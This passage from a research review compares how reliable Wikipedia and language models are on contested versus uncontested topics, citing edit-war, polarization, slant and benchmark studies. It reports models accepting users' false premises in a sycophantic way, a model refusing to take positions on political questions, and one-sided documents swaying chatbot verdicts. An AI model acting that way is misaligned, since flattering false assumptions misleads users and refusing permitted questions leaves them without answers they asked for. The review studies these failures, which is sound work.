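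The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, objected to how the press reported the study. In *Wikimedia Responds*, Maher and Barbara wrote for the foundation that people naturally edit articles on controversial subjects more often, and that the study offered only a handful of anecdotes about inaccuracy. They noted that one of the study's authors had since denied claiming any link between edit rates and accuracy. They also pointed out that seven articles is a tiny sample, and cited earlier research in which articles with more edits were higher quality.

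The foundation has the stronger argument. Wilson and Likens never counted errors, so their data can't show whether the disputed articles were less accurate. Even the edit rates may have little to do with politics. Readers viewed the disputed articles more, and those articles had no more edits per view than the others, as the table's last column shows. The comparison is rough, because the view counts begin only in 2008 and include visits by computer programs.

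The anecdotes also concern vandals rather than factions. In December 2011 someone changed "research continued" to "research on elfs continued", and the change lasted more than seven hours, or about 860 views at the article's average traffic. Probably few readers believed it. A more dangerous edit briefly reversed the statement that acid rain is too dilute to harm human health directly. Nothing suggests that either editor was promoting a position on environmental policy.

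The foundation's evidence is no stronger. Famous subjects attract both more edits and more people who know the subject, so the number of edits may not be what makes those articles good. Maher and Barbara say that editors correct the vast majority of inaccurate content within minutes, but they give no figures. Their reply also doesn't answer Likens's practical complaint that a specialist who corrects a busy article has to keep coming back to defend the correction, which many specialists won't do.

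### Editors' politics and article quality

Shi and colleagues studied about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science, using every edit up to December 2016. They found that groups of editors with opposed politics tended to produce better articles than like-minded groups, which suggests that disputes between editors don't generally damage articles.

They couldn't ask hundreds of thousands of editors how they vote, so they inferred each person's politics from what he or she had written. Wikipedia sorts articles into categories, including "Liberalism in the United States" and "Conservatism in the United States". If an editor has added *K* bytes of text to political articles in total, and *X* of those bytes to conservative ones, the estimated conservative share is

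$$\frac{X + a}{K + a + b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that pull people with little text towards the middle. The team then stretched the result to run from −1 for the most liberal editors to +1 for the most conservative. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1,000. Someone who has written only 200 bytes, all in conservative articles, scores +0.09, while someone who has written 50,000 bytes there scores +0.96.

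An article's polarization is the variance of its editors' scores, a standard measure of how far apart the scores are. If half the editors score +0.5 and half −0.5, the polarization is 0.25. If they all have the same score, the polarization is zero, whether they are all moderates or all conservatives.

These scores correlate only weakly with the politics editors reported in the team's survey. The correlation was 0.35 with party affiliation, based on 28 Americans, and 0.25 with self-described ideology, based on 41. Someone who mostly edits conservative articles may be a critic of conservatives. The team could score only 1.5% of the editors of social issues articles and 4.3% of the editors of science articles, because the rest had never worked on a political article.

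A program called wikiclass graded the articles. Wikipedia's editors use six grades, from "stub" for a bare outline to "featured article" for the best, and wikiclass was trained to predict them from the text. Its predictions are correct 62.9% of the time and within one grade 90.7% of the time.

More polarized groups produced articles with higher grades, even after adjustments for the article's length, the number of edits and editors, the editors' experience and their average political lean. Shi and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. When polarization rises by one unit, the odds that an article is in a higher grade rather than a lower one multiply by 18.57 for politics, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. (The paper's table gives slightly different values for politics and science, 18.88 and 1.79.)

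The odds ratio of 18.57 is for a one-unit increase in polarization, which is larger than the difference between any two articles in the data. One is the highest polarization possible, and it would require half of an article's editors to be at the liberal extreme and the other half at the conservative extreme. The highest value in the data is 0.822 and the average is 0.074. A more realistic difference between two articles is 0.048, the standard deviation across all three subjects. Raising each odds ratio to the power of 0.048 gives the odds ratio for a difference of that size.

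| Subject | Odds ratio for a one-unit change | Odds ratio for a change of 0.048 | A 50% chance of a higher grade becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 18.57 | 1.15 | 53.5% |
| Social issues | 2.06 | 1.04 | 50.9% |
| Science | 1.90 | 1.03 | 50.8% |

So the association is real but small. The true effect could be larger, since noisy political scores tend to hide part of it.

An article's grade also doesn't measure how many errors it contains. Misha Teplitskiy, one of the researchers, told Nautilus in *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* that the criteria amount to whether an article is readable, comprehensive, well sourced, at the right level and linked to other articles. A false statement with a footnote wouldn't lower the grade much. Bayer found errors in nearly all the featured articles he checked.

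The study also doesn't prove that political disagreement improves articles. People who choose to work with opponents may simply be better editors, and a randomly assigned mixed group might do worse. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this. Their study also compares groups of editors rather than topics, so it doesn't show whether articles on abortion are better or worse than articles on helium. But it is evidence against the idea that opposed editors generally ruin an article.

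The talk pages may explain this. Polarized groups had longer arguments about fewer subjects, were less abusive, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. One editor recalled an intense conflict over an article about homosexuality, but admitted that it had left the article "in a better state". The survey also found conflicts of a different kind, in which a lone editor tried to correct an article that a group of like-minded people controlled. These were nastier and often ended in bans.

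### Slant in articles on US politics

Greenstein and Zhu measured political slant more directly, by comparing 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica articles on the same subjects in US politics, all from June 8, 2012. With matched pairs, nobody has to decide what a perfectly neutral article on civil rights would look like, but the comparison shows only which of two articles leans further.

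The method relies on 1,000 phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's. For example, Republicans tend to say "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax". An article's slant is negative if its phrases lean Democratic and positive if they lean Republican. Its bias is the distance of its slant from zero.

Wikipedia's articles leaned slightly more Democratic than Britannica's and were more biased. The difference in slant was statistically significant in only 4 of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia's articles on civil rights, corporations and government leaned more Democratic than Britannica's, and its articles on immigration leaned more Republican.

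Much of the difference in bias between Wikipedia and Britannica comes from article length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, and a longer article has more room for loaded phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased, though Greenstein and Zhu call the difference barely meaningful. Bias per word seems the fairer measure for a reader who wants to know whether a given passage is slanted, and by that measure Wikipedia's editors did about as well as Britannica's experts on heavily disputed subjects.

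Articles with more revisions also had less bias, with a drop of 0.01 for each doubling of revisions. Each doubling of length was associated with a rise of 0.02. The average article already had 1,924 revisions but was still more biased than Britannica.

The study does not establish that arguing makes an article more neutral, because it looked at each article on a single day, and articles that attract many revisions may differ in other ways. In an earlier study of 28,382 political articles, the same researchers found that the slant of individual articles changed little as people revised them. Wikipedia as a whole became more balanced mostly because newer articles leaned the opposite way from older ones.

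Slant is a sensible measure for value disputes, where fairness to both sides is most of what a reader can expect. It is much less useful for politicised facts, because an article on climate change could use both parties' phrases equally and still be wrong about the climate.

### Articles that one side controls

The worst failures happened where one group of editors won. According to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023), a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. Editors who objected were reverted, blocked and banned.

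This affected the facts in the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that the Ustaše, Croatia's fascist rulers, ran during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian edition also gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as much lower figures from people known for denying the crimes there. The article looked neutral because it had sources and presented more than one view, but the people deciding which sources were reliable all belonged to one side.

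Edit counts would be a poor way to find an article that one side has captured. The controversy measure *M* depends on experienced editors reverting each other, which stops when administrators block one side. A captured article could therefore score lower than one that both sides are still fighting over, even if it contains more falsehoods.

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed people from the Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia to learn why the Croatian edition was captured and the Serbian one apparently was not. They propose that three conditions together made capture possible: the Croatian edition was a valuable target, its early leaders were slow to share power, and its editors relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. The edition was also small, averaging 181 active editors a month since 2016. Volunteers had removed many of its administrators by the end of 2020.

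The Serbian edition no longer looks like a clear example of a community that avoided what happened in Croatia. The magazine *Vreme* reported in 2024 that some Serbian articles minimised Serbian war crimes, and in March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned several right-wing administrators and users who supported Serbia's ruling party. The three conditions may still explain the Croatian case.

In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Grabowski and Klein argue that something similar to the capture of small editions happened in part of the English Wikipedia, which has far more editors than any other edition. They say that a group of committed editors spent a decade promoting a Polish nationalist version of events, in articles that played down Polish antisemitism and exaggerated how much Poles did to save Jews. Klein writes in a summary for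 Chapman University, *Exposing the Holocaust Lies on the Dark Side of Wikipedia* (2023), that they examined two dozen articles and more than 300 pages of editors' discussions, and found dozens of distortions.

Grabowski told the University of Ottawa, in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, that the group of editors made it "practically impossible" to correct the articles. If he is right, experienced editors used talk pages and sourcing rules to keep the errors in place.

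Reactions differed even among contributors to Wikipedia's research newsletter. In the March 2023 issue, by TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer (2023), TeBlunthuis reviewed the study favourably and called its demonstration of misleading coverage an important contribution. Konieczny later published a reply in the journal *Holocaust Studies*, arguing that the study's main conclusions were misleading or false. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the most serious disputes, opened a case and banned two editors from the subject. The committee judges editors' conduct, not article content, so its ruling supports the complaint about conduct but does not settle the argument about history.

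Two dozen articles on one subject can't show how common such distortion is in the English Wikipedia. But the case suggests that an edition's size offers limited protection against it. Millions of people can edit an article on wartime Poland, but few can read Polish sources or have the patience to argue about them for years, so a handful of determined people may be enough to form a majority on a specialised subject.

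### Whether Wikipedia is less reliable on contested topics

The premise remains unproven without error counts for contested articles. But these studies suggest that it is too simple, and that whether it holds depends partly on the kind of dispute.

Wikipedia's rules favour the experts on politicised facts, because the sources it considers reliable mostly agree with them. *A diachronic perspective on citation latency in Wikipedia articles on CRISPR/Cas-9* cites a case study by Estevez and Cukierman that found Wikipedia's coverage of climate science tends to follow the scientific consensus. *Citation needed?*, a study of English articles about COVID-19 in the first wave of the pandemic, concluded that Wikipedia's safeguards had "withstood the test", though it examined sources rather than counting errors. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that Wikipedia became firmer against pseudoscience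 partly because editors who favoured fringe views left.

Steinsson's account suggests that disagreement between editors doesn't always improve articles. The Croatian Wikipedia was ruined when one side drove out the other, but the same process may have improved the English articles on pseudoscience, because experts agreed with the side that stayed. Keeping both sides involved is most valuable when it isn't obvious which is right, or when the people in charge are wrong.

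The risk to Wikipedia articles seems greatest in national history. Experts may largely agree about what happened at Jasenovac, but most of the people who want to write about it in Croatian share a national stake in the answer. On value disputes in US politics, the evidence from Britannica suggests that Wikipedia's slant is modest. There is hardly any evidence on open questions.

An article's openness to changes by opponents and outsiders is probably a better sign of its reliability than whether its topic is contested. By the end of 2016, more than 4,600 people had edited the English article on global warming, by Shi and colleagues' count, and many of them must have disagreed. The rule of thumb that articles on contested topics are less reliable would wrongly make a reader more suspicious of that article than of a quiet page on a minor Ustaše official in the Croatian Wikipedia of 2015.

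## Factual errors by language models on contested and uncontested topics

Few tests compare language models' factual accuracy on contested and uncontested topics, and those that do give little sign that models get more facts wrong because a topic is contested. Most of the tests below cover only political material or deliberately leave out disputed questions. Those limited to politics measure how often models are wrong about it, but can't show whether controversy causes the errors. The effect of controversy should be easier to measure in language models than in Wikipedia, because researchers can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, decide in advance which are contested, and check every answer against the same key.

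### Fact-checking across topics and languages

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had rated between 2007 and 2024. The team asked five models to label each claim true or false, or to answer "no verdict". Fact-checkers use many different ratings, so the team counted "mostly true" as true and "partly false" or "misleading" as false.

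The team broke the errors down by topic only for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. It got 37.1% of the claims about the economy and the environment wrong, but only 21.9% of those about health and pandemics. This gap is at most weak evidence against the idea that controversy caused the errors. People fought over pandemic claims as bitterly as over anything in economics, but both topics mix disputed and undisputed claims, and the collection has no uncontested topic to compare them with.

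The kind of claim probably matters more. One German claim in the collection was that the coronavirus contained parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory. All five models correctly labelled it false. An Indonesian claim was that the shop chain Alfamart was giving away 6,000 coupons to help fight COVID-19. That was also false, but four models labelled it true and the fifth gave no verdict. Many articles have debunked the first claim, a notorious conspiracy theory. Hardly anyone argues about the coupons, so a model can judge that claim by little except how plausible it sounds.

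The paper's title refers to a second comparison. All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims worded as opinions.

| Model | Gave no verdict | Accuracy, stated as fact | Accuracy, worded as opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (small) | 10.4% | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (large) | 25.6% | 45.0% | 57.5% |
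| Mixtral | 36.7% | 43.2% | 60.9% |

These results are not evidence that models do better on value disputes. GPT-3.5 sorted the claims into facts and opinions by their wording, and its "opinions" included the claim about HIV and a claim that Bernie Sanders's health plan would let Republican governors take away people's Medicaid. Fact-checkers had rated every claim in the collection, so even the "opinions" contained something that could be checked.

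The accuracy figures also cover only the claims on which a model gave a verdict. GPT-4o was right 73.3% of the time when it answered, but it declined so often that it correctly labelled only about 42% of all the claims, compared with about 58% for GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5's error rate varied more by language than by topic. It ranged from 12.5% in Dutch to 49.9% in Serbian, a gap more than twice as wide as the one between health and the economy. The rate was highest, at 67.6%, for Serbian claims from before 2019 that were about the economy or environment and stated as facts. It was lowest, at 5.2%, for German opinions about health from after 2019. The topic rates are not adjusted for language or date, so if economic claims are more often in Serbian, or more often old, some of the gap between topics is due to language or date.

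The mix of true and false claims could also distort the topic figures. A model that labels any suspicious claim false will do well on a topic where fact-checkers mostly examined false claims, whether or not it knows the subject. Saju and colleagues suspect that models judge claims partly by their tone and plausibility. GPT-3.5 was right on 79.8% of the claims made after its training data ended and 66.1% of the earlier ones, which is hard to explain if it was relying on memory.

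All five models are now old. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 somewhat newer ones, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on more than 6,000 claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Without web search, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of PolitiFact's six ratings equal weight. Models that reason at length before answering did little better, and web search helped only moderately.

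Those scores are so low partly because PolitiFact uses six ratings. A model that rates a claim "half true" when PolitiFact rated it "mostly true" gets no credit. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false. Choosing between neighbouring ratings is a matter of judgement, so a mismatch there isn't quite the same as a factual error.

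Scores rose as high as 0.90 when the team gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mainly had to find the right summary and copy the rating. The study also can't show whether controversy causes errors, because nearly everything PolitiFact checks is political and the main scores pool all the topics.

### Party positions and false assumptions

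Questions about what political parties want have clear answers even on contested topics. Germans disagree about whether the country should have permanent border controls, but they can agree that the far-right party AfD supports them. A test on party positions therefore measures whether models get facts right on topics where people disagree over values.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, took such facts from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps voters compare parties. They used four parties' positions on 38 statements, given before the 2024 European election, and asked about each position in three ways.

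1. A direct question where the right answer is yes, such as whether it is true that the AfD favours permanent border controls.
2. A direct question where the right answer is no, such as whether it is true that the AfD does not favour them.
3. A loaded question that takes a falsehood for granted, such as whether voters resented the fact that the AfD does not favour them. A good reply points out that the AfD does.

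Each model received every question three times, in German, and people read the replies. Replies to the loaded questions either rejected the false assumption, went along with it, or were too vague to tell which.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (small) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, correct answer yes | 89.5% | 52.7% | 80.1% |
| Direct questions, correct answer no | 63.6% | 50.2% | 43.1% |
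| All direct questions | 76.5% | 51.4% | 61.6% |
| Loaded questions, rejected the assumption | 38.1% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Loaded questions, went along with it | 41.4% | 31.3% | 64.1% |

On the direct questions, the small Llama model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it showed almost no knowledge of the parties' positions. GPT-4o and Mistral both did much better when the right answer was yes. Mistral got 80% of those questions right, but much of that came from a tendency to agree. This is a good reason to ask each question in two forms, one where the right answer is yes and one where it is no.

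Lack of knowledge explains only part of the failure on loaded questions. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six related direct questions correctly, it rejected the loaded question's false assumption in all three replies only 52.7% of the time. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face. This overlaps with sycophancy, though here the user has assumed something rather than stated a view.

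The study has no loaded questions on uncontested topics, so it can't show that politics makes the problem worse. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models also handle false assumptions poorly in ordinary questions. The differences between parties also suggest that controversy isn't the cause. Where GPT-4o had strong knowledge of the facts, it corrected falsehoods most reliably about the AfD (56.9%), followed by the left-wing party Die Linke (51.6%). These parties are at the two ends of the political spectrum, and people argue about them more than about the parties in the centre.

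The models in that study date from the spring of 2024, and two of the three were small. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch national elections. In most of the tests, the model had to tell a voter where a party stood using a passage that gave the party's position and reasons, rather than from memory. The team then changed the passage in five ways to see what went wrong.

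The score averages ratings of whether the answer represents the passage correctly, avoids taking sides, and shows a level of confidence that suits the evidence. These are the German results, averaged over the three models.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| A clear passage | 97% |
| The clear passage among four irrelevant ones | within 1 point of 97% |
| A passage giving an opposing party's position as this party's | within 1 point of 97% |
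| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| Two passages that contradict each other | 80% |

People disagree about the policies in every row of this table, but the models still scored 97% when given a clear passage, so public controversy alone doesn't seem to make them misreport a subject. Their scores fell when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory. When passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often went with the first one.

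Controversy could still cause errors indirectly. A model that searches the web about a disputed subject probably finds conflicting pages more often than one that looks up the boiling point of ethanol. The experiment by Peters and colleagues shows that such conflicts cause problems. It doesn't show how often they arise in practice, because the researchers created the contradictions themselves by adding a passage from a different party. Their design controls exactly what the model reads, which audits of public chatbots do not.

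One condition, in which the relevant passage was missing, gives some evidence of how accurately the models answer from memory. GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually stated that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Both figures are higher than GPT-4o's 76.5% on direct questions, but the tests differ, and Claude and Qwen may have answered mainly where their recall was good. The benchmark penalizes these answers even when they are correct, so 86% isn't an accuracy rate. Three smaller models assigned the scores, and no person checked their judgments.

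### Articles written from memory

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because its topics were chosen to differ in how contested they are. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 wrote encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. Two topics were contested, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, and one was neutral, ancient Babylon. Each model covered roughly 1,000 subjects per topic and wrote each set of articles three times, once each with instructions to be neutral, left-leaning and conservative.

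A fourth model, GPT-4.1-nano, then checked the articles.

1. It extracted up to ten claims from an article, each stating a single fact.
2. The software fetched the Wikipedia page on the same subject, using only the subject's name, so that the article under test could not influence the evidence.
3. The checker labelled each claim as supported by the page, refuted by it, or impossible to verify from it.

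On every topic, fewer than 3% of each model's claims were false. For DeepSeek-V3, the share was 1.8% on Babylon and 2.3% on each of the two contested topics. GPT-5-mini's precision, the share of its verifiable claims that were correct, ranged only from 98.3% to 99.4% across the three topics.

The gap of half a percentage point is small enough that the checker's mistakes could easily have produced it. A person reviewed 99 claims, of which the checker had labelled 33 supported, 33 refuted and 33 unverifiable, and judged only 24 of the 99 to be refuted. The checker evidently labelled too many claims as refuted. If it made that mistake more often with sentences about colonial history than with sentences about Babylonian kings, the gap might not exist.

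The share of claims the checker could verify varied much more. It could not verify 35.1% of Llama's claims about Dutch colonisation. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to thinner coverage in the English Wikipedia, which reflects language and obscurity rather than dispute. The share of verifiable claims also fell when GPT-5-mini began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and followed links to increasingly obscure subjects. Wikipedia confirmed 94% of the claims one link away but only 56% six links away, while the share of false claims stayed at or below 2%. A companion paper with almost the same name, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), lets readers browse the verdicts on the 20,092 claims behind this result.

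A second comparison in the same study used fame instead of topic. Among subjects drawn at random from GPT-5-mini's articles, 1.2% of claims were false and 30.5% unverifiable. When the system wrote about the subjects of the 1,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles, 0.8% were false and 13.3% unverifiable. Heavily edited articles include many of the most disputed ones, so if the rule of thumb held for models, these rates should have been higher than in the random sample. But the subjects of these articles are also famous, which could hide a harmful effect of controversy.

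The checker had instructions to avoid extracting opinions and hedged statements. It might therefore skip a sentence saying that historians disagree about how many people a colonial war killed, but it would check the date the war began. The low error rates therefore apply mostly to the undisputed facts within contested topics. The checker also treats Wikipedia as correct, so it would miss any error the model had learned from Wikipedia.

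On Dutch colonisation, articles by the left-leaning persona used words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" 5.6 more times per thousand words than articles by the conservative one, while on Babylon the differences between the political personas were not statistically significant. Yet for the same model and topic, the personas' precision never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. Two articles on a colonial governor could each contain almost no false statements and still leave readers with very different impressions of him.

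### Errors in ordinary conversations

Test questions may not resemble what people ask chatbots. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, studied 400 real conversations from a public collection of a million. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 replies, counting any reply that contradicted known facts, the conversation so far or the user's request.

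| Topic of the conversation | Replies with hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Maths and number problems | 60.0% |
| Dates, time and calendar information | 60.0% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42.1% |
| Medical and health information | 36.4% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32.1% |
| Finance and investment | 28.1% |
| Philosophy, definitions and legal concepts | 0.0% |

The models did worst on arithmetic and calendars, two topics that nobody disputes, because those tasks require exact steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. They performed close to their average on world affairs, where users asked about the war in Ukraine, among other things. These results are strong evidence that a model can be very unreliable on an uncontested topic.

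The study is weaker evidence about how topics rank. Its 400 conversations cover 24 topics, or about 17 per topic on average, so a few more or fewer hallucinations in a topic would change the order. Only 157 of the 251 hallucinations contradicted known facts. Most of the others failed to do what the user asked. For example, one user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model explained what they are. The team also removed conversations that a filter had flagged as unsafe or toxic, which may have excluded some of the angrier political ones.

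The conversations took place between April and August 2023. Nearly half were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from that year, and 1.25% were with GPT-4. Models have since become much better at mathematics, so the 60% figure is out of date. In a new sample, a different topic would probably rank first for errors, and it might be a contested one.

### Why scores by subject don't settle the question

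Several newer benchmarks cover a wide range of subjects, but the way researchers build them makes it unreliable to compare a model's scores across subjects, such as social science and engineering.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the best accuracy at launch, 39%, though newer models have since replaced them. A program filtered out ambiguous questions so that each remaining one has a single correct answer. This is sensible for a test of knowledge, but it also removes most open questions and every value dispute. The remaining social science questions are about names, dates and figures.

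The program also tested its questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the questions were difficult enough. If it discarded the easy ones in every subject, the scores no longer show which subjects are easier for models. Jackson and colleagues then rescale the results within each subject in their chart, so readers can see which model is best at law but not whether models do better on law than on health. The leading models in the six fields come from three different laboratories.

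Some answer keys are also hard to verify. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, the reviewers confirmed that more than 92% of the questions were sound. In the humanities and social sciences, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers, and they could not tell whether most of the rest were right or wrong. A model that scores badly on such questions may be making mistakes, or it may be giving defensible answers that differ from the key.

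Physics and engineering did about as badly as the humanities, so the subjective nature of the humanities does not fully explain the poor results. Answer keys can be uncertain because a question is obscure or badly worded, as well as because scholars disagree.

Language models may be especially unreliable on history. In *HalluScore* (2026), most models invented facts unusually often on historical questions, about as often as on questions designed to trick them. But this rate covers history as a whole, so it can't show whether dispute causes the errors. The same is true of the rate of contradictions in Wikipedia's history articles.

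### Matching questions for difficulty

Suppose a model answers 100 contested and 100 uncontested questions, and the contested set happens to contain more hard ones. The difference in difficulty alone could lead the model to make more errors on the contested set.

| | Contested | Uncontested |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 27 of 30 correct (90%) | 63 of 70 correct (90%) |
| Hard questions | 35 of 70 correct (50%) | 15 of 30 correct (50%) |
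| All questions | 62 of 100 correct (62%) | 78 of 100 correct (78%) |

The bottom row shows that the model is 16 percentage points less accurate on contested topics overall, but it does equally well on both kinds of question at each level of difficulty. The gap arises because a larger share of the contested questions are hard. If the researchers used 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each set, they would expect the model to answer 42 of the 60 correctly, or 70%, in both sets.

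Matching can also reveal a gap that the raw scores hide. Suppose 70 of 100 contested questions are easy and 30 are hard, because most are about famous subjects, while 30 of 100 uncontested questions are easy and 70 are hard. Suppose too that controversy lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 80% on easy questions and from 50% to 40% on hard ones. The model would then answer 68 contested questions correctly and 62 uncontested ones, so its contested score would be higher even though it does worse on contested questions at each level of difficulty. This could be what happened with the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles.

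None of the studies above compared matched sets of contested and uncontested topics. Saeed and Razniewski came closest by choosing a neutral topic for contrast, but they did not match the subjects for fame or difficulty. Saju and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of a claim's age, language and type, but their collection contained only claims that a fact-checker had thought worth examining.

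The main obstacle is deciding which questions are equally hard. The share of people who answer correctly is a poor measure of difficulty for politicised facts, because people may reject an answer out of loyalty, as many of the Americans asked about evolution apparently did. How often other models answer correctly is also a flawed measure, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *HalluScore*, two models from the Qwen family shared 69.8% of their factual errors. If controversy misleads all models in the same way, contested questions will look hard by this measure, and matching them with uncontested questions that look equally hard will hide the effect of controversy.

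It would be better to match questions on features that don't depend on anyone's answers, such as how often the subject appears in public text, how recent the fact is, what language the question is in, and whether it asks for a yes or no, a name or an exact number. A researcher could pair a question about when a country legalised abortion with one about when it adopted decimal currency. For politicised facts, a question about whether vaccines cause autism could go with one about whether reading in dim light ruins your eyesight. Both are common beliefs that experts reject, but only the first is politically charged.

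Such a test is feasible. It would need roughly 1,400 questions of each kind, far fewer than Saju and colleagues used, to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 65%. It would cover politicised facts and the undisputed facts within contested topics, but it could not cover open questions or value disputes in the same way.

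## Chatbots and an AI-written encyclopedia in public use

Most of the fixed-question tests made models answer from memory. Chatbots can usually search the web, so their mistakes on contested topics may come from the pages they find rather than from their training. Search can also provide information from after a model's training data ends. Anthropic tells users that Claude doesn't automatically know about election results or candidates from after that point, but can look them up when web search is on.

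### How documents change a chatbot's answer

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, describe how a typical search product works.

1. The model turns the user's question into search queries.
2. A search tool finds documents and picks out the passages closest to the question.
3. A ranking program orders the passages by relevance, date and the credibility of the source.
4. The model reads the top passages and writes an answer, even if they disagree.

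Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many civilians the soldiers killed in 1944 in the border town that Anna and Ben argued about. If its search finds only Anna's local historian, the chatbot will probably answer 300, and if it finds only a source that Ben trusts, about 40. If it finds both, it has to give one figure or report the disagreement. Ben could see and challenge the figure of 300 on Wikipedia, but he never sees a chatbot's reply to someone else, and the next person to ask may get a different number.

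Triedman and Shmatikov tested the last of the four steps by giving models the documents directly. They took 107 debates from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that lists arguments for and against positions on subjects from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They reworded each question neutrally and made the models choose one of two positions. In different runs, they gave the models no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both.

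Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues when given no arguments. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when given only arguments against it, but adding a single argument in favour cut the negative verdicts to 6.7%.

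Triedman and Shmatikov combine such shifts into a score from 0 to 100 for each issue:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{9} \sum_c w_c \times |p_c - p_0| \times f_c$$

Here *p*₀ is the share of "pro" answers without arguments and *p*ᶜ is the share with a given set of arguments, *c*. The factor *f*ᶜ is 1 if the model's most common answer changes sides and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ᶜ is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 1 for a one-sided set. If a model's share of "pro" answers falls from 67% to 14% when it is given three arguments against and one in favour, that adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score.

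The five models that answered on all 107 issues averaged between 5.2 and 7.1. These averages look small partly because a score near 100 would require a model to abandon its first answer even when the arguments supported it. A model that started entirely on one side and always followed the majority of the arguments would score only about 33. The averages also include many issues on which the models hardly moved.

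All five models scored somewhat higher on the ten issues where they had disagreed most. Haiku went from 5.4 to 7.1. This is only weak evidence that controversy makes models easier to sway, because disagreement between models is different from disagreement between people. Fighting in ice hockey, for example, divided the models sharply.

Without documents to read, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time and on reparations for slavery 74.4% of the time. It stopped refusing once it had any arguments to read, even balanced ones. Testing how cautious a model is when it answers from memory may therefore be a poor guide to how cautious it is inside a search product.

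A change of stance isn't necessarily a mistake, since these questions are matters of opinion and a person might also change their mind after reading good arguments. The experiment doesn't show whether three bad documents could change a model's answer about a settled fact. It also made models choose between two positions, while a public chatbot can describe both.

### Facts from the day's news

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou of how often search goes wrong on ordinary facts. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from each of six regional BBC news services, 2,100 in total. They put each question to six chatbots on the day the news appeared. The questions asked for details such as exact figures, places and times, which leave little to argue about even when the story is political.

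The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% of questions correctly, and the six chatbots together got about 12% of their 12,600 answers wrong. These were multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

The chatbots had more trouble finding the right page than understanding it. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it answered from a page on the same theme that gave different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always answered correctly. This fits what Peters and colleagues found when they gave models passages on party positions.

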